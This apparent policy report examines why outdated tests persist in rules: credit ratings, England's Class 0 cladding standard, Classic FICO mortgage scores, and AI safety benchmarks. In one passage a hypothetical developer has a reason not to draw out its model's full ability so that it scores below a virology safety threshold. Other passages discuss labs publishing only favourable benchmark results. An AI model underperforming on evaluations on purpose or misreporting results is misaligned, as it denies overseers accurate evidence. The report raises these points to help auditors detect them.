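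Agencies therefore replaced required credit ratings with instructions to use judgement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped the rating requirement for money market funds and told their boards to decide whether a security "presents minimal credit risks". The boards have to consider the issuer's finances, sources of cash, ability to withstand bad events and competitive position. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, advised them to establish for themselves that the risk of default was low. Banks could still consult ratings, but had to document other evidence and make the final decision themselves.

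The SEC did not change the last of its rules, part of Regulation M, until June 2023. Regulation M restricts banks and companies from buying a security while they are selling a new issue of it, since their purchases could prop up the price. Debt rated investment grade was exempt. The SEC proposed one replacement for that exemption in 2011 and a different one in 2022. The final version relies on models that estimate the probability that a borrower will default.

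A commissioner's statement published by the SEC (2023) describes the new standard as designed to make evasion and manipulation difficult. In a separate statement (SEC, 2023), another commissioner supported the change but had doubts, asking why the SEC had not chosen a simpler measure, such as limiting the exemption to well-known issuers, why it did not allow market prices as well as the chosen kind of model, and how confident the staff were that they had set the threshold correctly. Neither commissioner explained the delay, but these questions suggest a likely reason, which is that any replacement for letter grades, which everyone could read, required choices about models and thresholds that people could reasonably dispute.

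### Whether reliance on ratings fell

Partnoy considers the bank and credit union regulators the best example of success, because they changed the text of their rules and also helped institutions change their habits. He finds that much of the reliance survived elsewhere.

Section 939A applied to federal agencies' regulations, so some reliance on credit ratings survived in other laws and rules. A federal statute on highway loans could still require investment-grade ratings from two rating agencies, and state laws and international banking rules could continue to refer to ratings. Some federal agencies even added new references. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule that tied certain companies' letter-of-credit requirements to a rating of BBB- or better.

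Investors also kept ratings in their own policies. In 2016 Los Angeles County and West Virginia adopted investment policies with minimum ratings. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, increased its reliance on ratings in late 2015 by limiting its approved agencies to Moody's, S&P and Fitch and setting credit limits based on their ratings. In a 2012 survey of one advisory firm's corporate clients, slightly more policies required AA or AAA ratings than in 2009.

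Partnoy adds that Moody's shares rose by about 355% between the signing of the act and January 2017, compared with 112% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. This is weaker evidence, because rating agencies also earn more when companies issue more bonds, and low interest rates encouraged companies to do so in those years. The investment policies are more direct evidence, but they are selected examples. None of these accounts includes a measurement of total reliance before and after the change, so they show at most that reliance fell in federal regulations, probably fell among banks and credit unions, and persisted among many other investors.

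### The case for keeping ratings

Before the crisis, some scholars defended the rating agencies because lower-rated companies defaulted more often. The agencies make the same argument. Partnoy replies that anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce grades that correlate with defaults. In earlier research, he and two colleagues found that the prices of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, reflected new information significantly faster than ratings did.

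This reply shows that ratings add little for an investor who already watches those prices. It is less persuasive about a town treasurer with a few million dollars to invest and no trading desk, who may find a cheap summary of public information useful even if it contains nothing new.

Mollengarden objects to the remedy. Congress said the problem was *over*reliance, which implies that some reliance is appropriate, and then ordered agencies to remove every reference to ratings. He compares this to fighting obesity by requiring everyone to stop eating. He thinks the section probably added cost and ambiguity without making regulators or investors any less dependent on ratings. In 2010, the acting head of one banking regulator had made a similar suggestion to the Senate, which was to keep ratings and require further analysis where they were likely to give an incomplete picture.

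The European Union was more cautious. Its 2013 regulation aimed to remove references to credit ratings from EU law by 2020, but only if appropriate alternatives were available. The first step was to identify references that could lead people to rely on ratings mechanically. Requiring alternatives avoids removing a measure before a substitute exists, but it also gives anyone who benefits from ratings a reason to argue that no substitute is good enough.

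Partnoy and defenders of ratings can both explain why ratings stayed in use after 2010. In Partnoy's view, decades of regulation made institutions dependent on ratings, and they find it hard to stop using them. A defender could say that CalPERS chose ratings freely because they were useful. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether new funds, which had no old policies or systems to replace, chose ratings as often as established ones.

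Partnoy's argument best explains why a bad rating kept its value. It does not require every rating to be worthless, and ratings failed far worse for mortgage securities than for ordinary corporate bonds. A rule that gave every AAA security the same privilege could not account for that difference. Regulators could have removed the privilege for mortgage securities first, while they looked for a substitute for the other ratings.

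### Class 0 and the outside walls of tall buildings

In England, a fire class called Class 0 stayed in official guidance for decades after large-scale tests showed that it could not predict how cladding burns. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes this history in detail. The Inquiry investigated the June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where 72 people died after flames spread through recently fitted cladding.

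Class 0 was the highest of the national classes for wall and ceiling linings. A product qualified if it was made entirely of materials that hardly burn, or if it passed two tests on small samples. One test heats the front of a 225-millimetre square for up to 20 minutes and compares the temperature of the gases with that from a board that does not burn. The other places a longer sample beside a hot panel for ten minutes, and flames must not spread more than 165 millimetres along the sample.

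Both tests were mainly for surfaces inside rooms, but building regulations had applied Class 0 to external cladding since 1965. The Inquiry could not understand why anyone had thought this appropriate. On the outside of a tower, fire can get behind the panels, reach their edges and climb for many storeys.

The panels on Grenfell Tower had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. In the small heating test, the aluminium can shield a core like this from the flame. The plastic then melts and flows away without igniting, and the panel can get a good result.

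From 1985 the regulations required only that external walls resist (in most versions, "adequately" resist) the spread of fire. A separate guide, Approved Document B, explained how to achieve this and recommended Class 0 for the outer surfaces of tall buildings. A builder could in principle ignore the guide and meet the requirement another way.

The Building Act 1984 made that unattractive. Under section 7, a builder accused of breaking the regulations could use compliance with the guide as evidence in their defence, while failure to follow it counted against them. Compliance did not give immunity, but the Inquiry found that contractors, designers and consultants came to treat the guide as "a de facto prescriptive code". Some may have done so cynically, but the Inquiry suspected that many more, including the officials who checked building work, just felt more comfortable with definite rules.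 Either way, people could check that a panel was Class 0 without considering whether the wall was safe.

### The early evidence against Class 0

In April 1991 a fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool with Class 0 plastic cladding. Nobody died. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated and blamed the lack of barriers in the gap behind the panels. Its report did not discuss whether the panels had burned, probably because the investigators thought Class 0 meant non-combustible.

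BRE then built a nine-metre test wall and tried ten cladding systems on it. Eight used Class 0 panels, and flames spread extensively over nearly all of them, often to the top. Raymond Connolly, who ran the tests, concluded in 1994 that the small tests did not reflect the danger of a complete cladding system. He and his colleagues later developed a standard full-scale test, which BRE published in 1998 and revised in 1999.

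A fire at Garnock Court in Scotland killed one resident in 1999, and a parliamentary committee held an inquiry. When BRE tested the cladding panels, they scored 20.8 on an index where Class 0 allows no more than 12, so they probably never met the standard. The fire was evidence of poor compliance with the guidance, not that Class 0 panels were dangerous.

The committee nevertheless identified the weakness of the small tests from other evidence. In December 1999 it recommended replacing the guide's existing requirements with a rule that all external cladding either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. It added that the government should not wait for a fire that killed many people before acting. The government replied that nobody had suggested during its recent review that the guidance was insufficient. The new edition of the guide kept Class 0 and mentioned the full-scale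 test as an alternative.

The clearest evidence came in 2001, when BRE tested a system made with aluminium panels that had polyethylene cores. The panels had achieved Class 0 in the small tests. In the full-scale test, the system exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test wall, and staff had to put the fire out.

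The same project tested eleven products that their makers sold as Class 0, and only four met the requirements. A product sold as Class 0 might therefore not meet them, and one that did could still be extremely dangerous.

### Why Class 0 stayed

The government department responsible for building regulations could have changed the guide at any time through the normal procedure. The Inquiry gives several reasons why it did not.

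Nobody took responsibility for the 2001 result. BRE's report said only that the panel had performed badly in other tests and that the guidance "might require further consideration". BRE's staff thought the department should decide what to do, while the official who received the report thought BRE should explain how serious the result was. The department did not tell ministers or the industry, and the results stayed unpublished until after the Grenfell fire. Inside Housing's *Recommendation to review guidance following catastrophic test on Grenfell style cladding* reports an official's evidence that the recommendation "just got missed".

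Officials also believed that they had already forbidden these panels on tall buildings. The panels met Class 0, the guide's standard for surfaces, but officials thought that using them there would break the general requirement for walls to resist fire. Builders mostly followed the guide, though, and its explicit warning that Class 0 might not be enough disappeared in 2006.

A larger reform then prolonged the use of Class 0. Britain had to recognise new European fire tests, and from 2002 the guide listed a European class alongside Class 0. The department had agreed to limit that revision to adding the European tests, so it did not reconsider whether Class 0 was suitable. It expected to keep the national classes for about three years but set no end date, and they stayed for another 16 years.

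In 2003 BRE published a new edition of its guide to full-scale testing that left out an earlier warning about the limits of small-scale tests. The Inquiry thought commercial considerations had probably played a part in the deletion. Later, ministers' enthusiasm for reducing regulation dominated the department's thinking. By 2016 the department was well aware of the danger from combustible cladding, but one relatively junior official was still largely responsible for its own guidance.

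Class 0 was only one cause of the disaster. The Inquiry found many others, including manufacturers deliberately misleading their customers about fire tests. A better standard would have made it much harder to sell a polyethylene panel that met the guidance on surfaces, though it would not have stopped a determined company from misrepresenting its results.

The withdrawal took place in stages. In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high, and Class 0 stopped being an accepted standard for them. In March 2025 the government removed the remaining national classes for how materials react to fire from the guide. It is due to remove a separate set of classes, for how long a structure can withstand fire, in September 2029. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report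 Government Response One Year On* (2026) includes a "Fundamental Review" of the guidance in the government's ongoing work.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Credit ratings | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the weakness | Some academics and large investors before 2007, and the public by 2008 | BRE staff from the early 1990s, and officials who received their reports |
| Who could amend the rule | Congress, each federal agency, the states, and investors for their own policies | One government department |
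| Was a better test available? | Several partial substitutes | A full-scale test, from 1998 |
| What finally moved it | A financial crisis, then an act of Congress | A fire that killed 72 people |
| What happened next | Slow removal from regulations, with continued use by many investors | A ban on combustible cladding for many tall buildings, then full withdrawal |

Class 0 is a clear case of lock-in because the guide still accepted the old test even though it did not predict how cladding would burn and a better one was available. Credit ratings are a less clear case because people still disagree about whether any single substitute was better for every use.

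A rule can be slow to fix even when it has one owner instead of being spread across dozens of agencies and thousands of investment policies. The single department responsible waited 16 years after the full-scale test of 2001. An inventory should therefore record who can amend a reference, who must look at new evidence, and by when they must respond. Requiring the evidence to be published would also help, since a fire engineer or a journalist who had seen the 2001 results could have raised the alarm.

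Adding a better, full-scale test as an option did not displace the old small tests either, because a manufacturer whose panel would fail the full-scale test could still use the small ones. If regulators accept both version 1.0 and version 2.0 of an AI test, companies whose systems do badly on version 2.0 will have a strong incentive to keep using version 1.0.

### How far AI evaluations resemble them

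The closest parallel is between Class 0 and a chatbot test applied to an agent that makes payments, because both are used beyond what the test measures. Class 0 came from tests for the inside of rooms, but regulators used it on the outside of towers.

No AI law in the inventory requires a set score on one dated benchmark for market access, so AI evaluations do not yet have a regulatory licence like the one Partnoy describes. Private rules come closer, since an AIUC-1 certificate can give a company access to insurance and some buyers ask for one.

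Rule-out tests can create a licence that rewards a low score. In the invented example from California, a developer promised extra security for any model that scored above 60% on a virology test. Suppose the security costs $20 million, and the developer's new model scores 55% on the old test but 70% on a newer, more realistic one. The developer can save $20 million by keeping the old test in its framework. It would also have a reason not to try too hard to get the model's best performance. An auditor therefore has to check a rule-out test for results that are too low, rather than the inflated results people expect from a rating agency, whose customers want high grades.

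AI law already includes protection from blame. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that follow such a standard will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standard names a particular test, a provider will be legally safer using that test than a better one. The liability shield that Trout and colleagues discuss, for companies with a recognised certificate, would have a similar effect.

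Current law leaves room to avoid repeating what happened with Class 0. The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluation, so a regulator can stop accepting an obsolete test without waiting for a new statute. AI developers have also been more open about some failures than BRE and the department were. Anthropic published its conclusion that its automated research tasks could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability in Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 2001 cladding test stayed secret for more than 16 years. But developers choose what to publish, and METR found that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of examples withheld from the public.

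The consequences of a mistake also last for different lengths of time in fire safety and AI. Cladding can stay on a building for decades, so correcting the guide did not protect people already living behind dangerous panels. An AI company can usually withdraw or restrict a hosted model within hours, although it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. But an AI test can go out of date much faster than a fire test.

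Anyone can check credit ratings against a long record of defaults. But serious harm from AI agents is so far rare and poorly recorded, as are fires in high-rise cladding. A regulator who waits for a clear pattern of losses may not act until after a disaster, so a bad result in a realistic test has to be enough to start a review.

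## Finding the shared costs and interests that keep it in use

An outdated test can also stay in use when no law or contract requires it. An insurer might keep asking for version 1.0 of the invented behaviour test because its reinsurer and competitors understand the scores. Changing tests would cost money, and the insurer could no longer compare new customers with old ones. Customers who score well on the test may want to keep it, and so may the company that sells it.

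### Why nobody wants to switch alone

A test is more useful when other institutions use it too, which economists call a network effect. If ten insurers accept the same test, a developer can run it once and send all ten the same result. The insurers can also pool their claims records to see whether the scores predict losses.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Ten institutions use an old test that by itself is worth 2 a year to each of them, in units of, say, $10,000. A new test would be worth 6. Either test is worth 1 more to an institution for each other institution that uses it, and switching costs 2.

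| Choice | Calculation | Value in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| All ten keep the old test | 2 + 9 | 11 each |
| One institution switches alone | 6 + 0 − 2 | 4 for that institution |
| All ten switch together | 6 + 9 − 2 | 13 each |

All ten would be better off if they switched together, but any one of them would lose 7 by switching alone. If the old test then stops predicting anything, its own value falls to 0, but an institution that keeps using it still gets 9, while one that switches alone gets 4. Ten sensible institutions could therefore keep using a test they all know no longer predicts anything.

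That result assumes that the benefits of sharing remain when the test stops being valid. Some would, since developers would still need to run only one test, and an underwriter could still defend a decision by pointing out that everyone else uses the same test. But pooled claims records are little help if the scores predict nothing. If each of the other users of the worthless test added only 0.5, staying would give 4.5, barely more than the 4 from switching alone.

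Switching becomes more attractive as more institutions switch. If k of the other nine institutions have switched, the next one gets 4 + k by switching and 11 − k by staying.

| Others that have switched | Value of switching | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 |

Once four other institutions have switched, the next one gains by switching too, which makes switching more attractive to the rest. If the old test is worthless, staying with it gives only 9 − k, so an institution gains by switching once three others have.

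The difficulty is getting the first few to switch. A trade association could pay the first institution 7 to make up its loss, the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1, after which the others would follow without payment. This would cost 16, while the ten institutions together would gain 20 from the switch. It would be cheaper for each institution to promise to switch on a set date if the other nine promise too, because none would then risk switching alone.

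### When staying is the better choice

If the new test is worth only 3, a joint switch gives each institution 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 in the first year, less than the 11 from staying, because the improvement over the old test is smaller than the cost of switching.

Institutions bear the switching cost once and get the improvement every year, so switching can become the better choice if the new test lasts. With these numbers, switching and keeping the old test are equal after two years (22 each), and switching is ahead after three (34 against 33). An AI safety test may not last that long. If users expect to replace the new test within a year, it has to be considerably better than the old one to justify switching.

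Institutions can also follow each other into a bad switch. If the new test is worth 3, then once six institutions have switched, the others gain by following, since they get 7 by switching and 5 by staying. Each of the ten then ends up with 10 for the year, instead of the 11 it would have had if all had stayed. An insurer that sees its competitors adopt a new test has a reason to follow them, but it should not take their decision as evidence that the test is much better.

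### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often people get stuck with an inferior standard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used the typewriter keyboard as an example. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists already knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet almost nobody switched.

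Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two kinds of customer arrive in random order, each naturally preferring a different technology. Every purchase makes the chosen technology more attractive to later customers. If one technology gets far enough ahead by chance, even customers who naturally prefer the other start buying the leading one. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run. When an outcome depends on early events in this way, it is called path dependence.

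Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the Navy study and noted that Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration gave the opposite result. Typists retrained on Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. After that, they improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who got extra training.

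Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that it is not an error to keep an inferior standard if switching would cost more than it gains, or to have chosen a standard that looked best at the time. They would count as errors only cases in which people knew of a better standard and could have switched to it at a worthwhile cost, but did not. They expect such cases to be rare, because the owner of a better standard can make money by organising the switch, for example by offering early users a low price.

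Both sides could accept the arithmetic in the ten-institution example. David and Arthur describe something like the case where the new test is worth 6, in which everyone would gain from switching but nobody starts. Liebowitz and Margolis think most real examples are closer to the case where it is worth 3. They would also expect somebody to provide the 16 needed to start a worthwhile switch.

This last argument is less convincing for many AI tests. A company that sells certificates can use its sales to pay early users, but a university group that gives away version 2.0 of its test has no such income. The QWERTY evidence is weak, but that doesn't show that lock-in is rare elsewhere. Class 0, the fire class for cladding, would probably meet even the stricter definition, though the official guide helped to keep it in use. To decide whether a test is a real case of lock-in, someone has to estimate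 how much better the alternative is and what switching would cost.

### How US mortgages came to depend on Classic FICO

The Classic FICO credit score shows how difficult those estimates can be. US lenders sell many of their home loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that turn the loans into bonds and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates both companies and has controlled them as conservator since 2008.

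A credit score summarises a person's borrowing history as a number, here between 300 and 850, with higher scores for people more likely to repay. In July 1995, Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual checks, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Freddie Mac's research on actual mortgages had found that the scores predicted loan performance well. That was sound evidence for adopting a test, and better than most AI safety evaluations have now.

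Classic FICO is a group of three old versions of the score, one for each of the national credit bureaus that hold people's borrowing records. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026) puts the requirement to use it at nearly 30 years. The rest of the industry built its own systems around the same numbers, as FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) explains:

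| User | What it built on Classic FICO |
|---|---|
| Guarantors | Minimum scores for some loans, fees, loan-approval software and reports to investors |
| Lenders | Their own approval rules, prices and software |
| Mortgage insurers | Premiums and contracts with reinsurers |
| Investors | Models of how many borrowers will default or repay early |
| Credit report resellers | Software that merges the three bureaus' reports |

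A new score would affect all of them. Mortgage insurers, for instance, would have to rebuild their pricing models and then file new premiums with every state insurance regulator. Firms told FHFA that they would need at least 12 to 24 months. They also agreed that the two guarantors should choose the same approach and timetable, which is the joint switch in the model.

The firms also could not convert old scores into new ones by adding a few points, because a score of 620 can mean a different risk of default under a different model, and each model ranks borrowers somewhat differently.

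Lenders that wanted to sell loans to the guarantors had to use Classic FICO. The guarantors and their regulator could change that rule, and they began trying to do so in 2014.

### Twelve years of trying to change the score

FHFA planned to choose a replacement for Classic FICO in 2018. That year Congress passed a law requiring a formal process for approving new scores, so the agency stopped its project and wrote a regulation, which it finished in August 2019. In October 2022, it approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which it said were more accurate (FHFA, 2022). It planned to require lenders to supply both scores, when available, with every loan after a transition of several years.

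Lenders, insurers and investors then needed to know how the new scores would have rated past loans. In July 2024, the guarantors published VantageScore 4.0 scores for about ten years of loans. In January 2025, FHFA dropped its target of introducing the new scores in the last quarter of that year and did not set another date. The guarantors did not agree terms with FICO for similar data until December 2025, and they published that data in July 2026.

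In July 2025, the regulator decided to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 instead of making everyone adopt two new scores together. The guarantors accepted the first VantageScore loans in spring 2026, twelve years after the effort began. Shared switching costs explain part of the delay, but so do the new law and the slow negotiations over data.

### Whether the newer scores were better

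In 2017 the case for switching was weak. The guarantors tested the newer scores then available, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0, and found "only marginal benefits". Their own approval software already predicted defaults more accurately than any of the scores, because it also used information such as income and savings. Fannie Mae's software used the score only to check that a borrower met a minimum. Replacing the score would have improved one input to decisions that depended mostly on other information.

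The evidence on the current models is mixed. *Cracking the tape* (2024), by the actuarial firm Milliman, compared Classic FICO with VantageScore 4.0 on 4.07 million loans. Both scores ranked borrowers well, and together they gave more information than either alone. But among loans made before the pandemic with scores above 740, default rates were about 17% higher for a given VantageScore than for the same Classic FICO score. An investor who put VantageScores into a model built for Classic FICO would underestimate losses on those loans.

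VantageScore's developer has claimed a substantial advantage in predicting defaults. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objected that the developer's study covered only 2019 loans to borrowers with Classic FICO scores of 720 or less, according to NMP's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up*. Classic FICO scores vary less in a sample selected by Classic FICO, which makes the score look less useful. Milliman's data has a milder form of the same problem, because the guarantors had bought all the loans under rules that used Classic FICO.

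On the full set of loans, Classic FICO did slightly better on two measures and VantageScore on a third, according to a commentary in National Mortgage News. VantageScore replied that even by AEI's calculation, its score was better at identifying the riskiest borrowers, with 32.9% of defaults falling in the tenth it rated riskiest, compared with 32.0% for Classic FICO.

FICO 10T may be a larger improvement. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026) found it more predictive than VantageScore 4.0 on every measure and type of mortgage examined. FICO commissioned the study, so a comparison paid for by neither seller would be more persuasive.

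Another possible benefit, besides accuracy, is that VantageScore can score about 33 million more adults whose credit history is too short or inactive for FICO, according to Once (2026), in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. The practical gain is probably smaller than this number suggests, because not all of them want a mortgage, and since 2017 the guarantors' software has been able to assess borrowers who have no score.

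### The position in 2026

The guarantors began with a trial of up to 50 lenders on 1 May. By the end of August, lenders had used VantageScore 4.0 for more than 9% of the loans the guarantors had turned into bonds since the trial began. All approved lenders could use it from 9 September. In late November, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a share above 20%.

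Another figure makes adoption look faster. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37% of September's applications in Fannie Mae's approval software included a VantageScore. But lenders can obtain both scores through the software and then use Classic FICO for the loan, so some may have obtained a VantageScore only for comparison.

Classic FICO remains in use. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) says the agency expects to retire it but has not set a date. FICO 10T is approved, but as of early October lenders could not yet use it for loans they sold to the guarantors.

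Private companies also turn mortgages into bonds, without a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that some of these bonds contain loans with new scores, but that the issuers typically supply Classic FICO scores as well. This is the clearest example here of an old test that stays in use even though no guarantor requires it. A likely reason is that investors and rating agencies still have models built on the old scores.

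The ten-institution model helps explain why adoption sped up. Once the guarantors accepted either score, a lender could switch without losing its main buyers, so other lenders' choices mattered much less. But switching still costs money. One study, reported in National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*, assumed a cost of $50,000 for a small lender and up to $1 million for a large one, with fees of $10 per FICO score and $4.33 per VantageScore. On those figures, a small lender that buys three scores per applicant saves $17 each time and recovers its $50,000 after about 2,900 applicants.

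VantageScore cited that study to support its product. FICO replied that the study used the wrong prices and left out investors, insurers and rating agencies. The omission matters because a lender's saving can create costs for everyone who uses its scores.

Lenders may also choose VantageScore because it makes a particular loan cheaper. Suppose fees fall at a score of 740, and a borrower has a Classic FICO score of 730 and a VantageScore of 745. The lender can use the VantageScore for this borrower and Classic FICO for the next. An executive at one large lender gave the example of a borrower who saves half a percentage point, or $1,500, on a $300,000 loan.

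In 2017 FHFA warned that lenders might pick the higher score for each loan, leaving the guarantors with more risk than they had charged for. It suggested making each lender commit to one score for a fixed period, such as a year. The 2026 policy instead allows a choice on every loan, although the agency says it will introduce safeguards where appropriate. Because lenders can pick whichever score is higher, VantageScore's growing share is weak evidence that they consider it more accurate.

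The sellers' interests are easier to see. FICO's shares fell by about 20% on 4 September, when FHFA's director ordered the guarantors to accept VantageScore from all lenders. The director also said FICO had raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. Investors evidently valued FICO's protected position highly, though part of the fall may reflect a separate proposal that day to require reports from two credit bureaus instead of three. The three bureaus that own VantageScore are not neutral either, because they also sell FICO's scores.

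Classic FICO is good evidence that shared costs can delay a change for years, but weaker evidence that the delay did much harm. Until 2022 the known alternatives were only slightly more accurate, so keeping the old score was probably reasonable. The delay became harder to justify after the regulator approved two scores as better, although even then the measured advantage of VantageScore 4.0 was small.

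### Why AI laboratories keep reporting old benchmarks

Mortgage lenders had to use the score their guarantors chose, but AI laboratories largely choose which benchmark results to publish. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that commercial incentives help keep flawed benchmarks in use, and cite Meta's Llama 4, which the company tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. Changing a benchmark can also undermine earlier claims. A laboratory that advertised its model as the safest on version 1.0 of a benchmark would not want to announce that the same model ranks fourth on version 2.0.

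A benchmark's authors may also resist replacing it, to protect their earlier work, software and reputations. San Joaquin and colleagues support these arguments with examples and citations but don't measure how much each incentive matters.

Incentives differ between developers. In the invented example, one developer's agent scores 98% on version 1.0 and 81% on version 2.0. A rival whose agent scores 98% on version 1.0 and 92% on version 2.0 would gain by publishing the newer result. Competition can therefore help to replace a test if some developer does well on the new one and buyers notice.

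Competition is more likely to make laboratories drop a saturated ability benchmark from their reports than a saturated behaviour test. A programming benchmark loses much of its advertising value when every model scores 99%, because nobody is ahead. But a 99% refusal rate still reassures a hospital that doesn't know every other agent has the same score.

Laboratories can also mislead buyers by choosing which results from current tests to publish. Suppose two models are equally safe and each comes first on 10 of 20 benchmarks by chance. If each laboratory publishes only the 10 on which its own model came first, both can claim to lead on every test they report. An insurer that wants to compare the models should ask for all 20 results, or choose the tests before either laboratory runs them.

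There is little evidence on how long old benchmarks stay in model reports. In one example, Anthropic still reported a score on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after saying that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks, some more than five years old, but did not count how many reports kept using each one after it became saturated.

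A researcher could measure this from public documents by listing each laboratory's system cards in order, marking when each test became saturated, and counting how many later cards still reported it. The researcher should count scores that support a safety conclusion separately from scores that only allow comparison with older models. For example, if six of the eight cards published after a test became saturated still report it, but only one uses it as evidence of safety, the laboratory is reporting it mainly to keep a record.

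Laboratories sometimes act against the incentive to keep a favourable test. Anthropic dropped biology tests that an earlier model had saturated. It also stopped using its automated research tasks to rule out danger, though it still reported some of them for comparison. OpenAI published faults it had found in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

Changing tests should also be cheaper for a laboratory than changing scores was for the mortgage industry. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers can run a new benchmark immediately on models already tested on the old one, because they usually don't need to retrain them. A laboratory that has kept its earlier models can therefore produce a history of scores on the new test, much as the guarantors did for old loans. An insurer would still need time to learn how the new scores relate to claims.

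Few institutions appear to have based their policies and prices on one dated AI test so far. Switching to another test will be harder once they have, so a known weakness in a widely used test is easier to deal with early.

### Finding the cause in a particular case

An investigator can ask each user separately whether it would switch to the new test if all the others did, and whether it would switch alone if switching were free. If a user would switch with the others but not alone, the main obstacle is coordination. A user that would refuse in both cases may benefit from the old test, or may have good reason to think the new one is no better. Comparing its scores on the two tests can help show which.

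| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users need to match each other | They say they would switch if the others did | A common date, or promises that take effect once enough users sign |
| Switching is expensive | They can list the software, contracts and filings they would have to change | Shared tools, or a switch when contracts come up for renewal |
| Users want an unbroken record | They adopt the new test but keep asking for old scores | New scores for past systems |
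| High scorers benefit | Companies support whichever test they do best on | Buyers or insurers choose the tests before they see the results |
| The seller benefits | It charges high prices, or pays for the studies that support its test | Independent comparisons, and permission to use a competing test |
| The new test is barely better | Independent studies find small differences | Keep the old test and set a date to look again |

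## Writing references to a test so that they can change

The people who draft a policy, tender or regulation decide how hard it will be to stop using the test it names. If the invented insurance policy requires "at least 95% on version 1.0", which is a static reference, the insurer and the customer have to amend the policy before any other test counts. If it requires "at least 95% on the current version", which is a dynamic reference, the requirement changes whenever the university group publishes a new version.

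### What can go wrong with each kind of reference

With a static reference, everyone knows what the requirement is. A developer can run version 1.0 before it signs, and a court can examine the same 1,000 requests three years later. But the requirement stays the same even after the test has stopped working.

A dynamic reference stays current only if the test's author keeps the test up to date. If version 1.0 saturates in September and the university group publishes version 2.0 in December, "the current version" is the saturated one for three months. If the group runs out of money and never publishes version 2.0, the dynamic reference works just like a static one.

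A fixed pass mark can also cause trouble. In December the developer's agent scores 98% on version 1.0 and 81% on version 2.0. Under a dynamic reference with a 95% pass mark, the agent would go from passing to failing in one day without having changed. A clause that lets the version change therefore has to let the pass mark change too, and somebody has to set the new one.

Indirect references need the same care. A contract might require a certificate under the July 2026 edition of a standard that itself calls for "current" tests. Unless the drafter specifies, it is unclear whether the contract fixes the tests as well as the standard.

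### Why US federal rules name a dated edition

US federal agencies cannot choose freely between the two. An agency can make an outside document legally binding by citing it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Section 51.1(f) of the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) limits this to the edition that the office has approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The regulation must also give the document's title, date and edition. eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, from the government's online code, shows no amendment to that part of the code between December 2022 and August 2026.

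Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, explains the reasons for the restriction. People need to be able to find out what the law requires on a given day. They also have a right to comment on most changes to regulations, and an automatic update would deprive them of it. Letting a private body rewrite a legal requirement may be unconstitutional, because it hands over power that Congress gave to the agency. Bremer puts most weight on the agency's need to judge each edition of a standard itself, since approving one edition doesn't guarantee that the next will serve the public as well.

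Suppose a regulation accepted whichever version of the invented test was current, and the university group began taking money from three developers. If the group then dropped the 200 hardest requests, every agent's score would rise, and the legal requirement would weaken without any official deciding to weaken it.

Federal rules also require that an incorporated document be reasonably available to the people it affects, and that the agency file a copy with the Office of the Federal Register. That makes sense for a crane standard, but if developers can read an AI test's 1,000 requests, the requests may end up in training data. An agency might get around this by incorporating only the procedure for writing and scoring the requests, though it would then have to convince the office that developers could still tell what the rule required of them.

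These restrictions apply to federal regulations. An insurer and its customer can agree to a dynamic reference, but the test's author could then change the price of the policy by revising the test, without consulting either of them.

### OSHA's outdated standards

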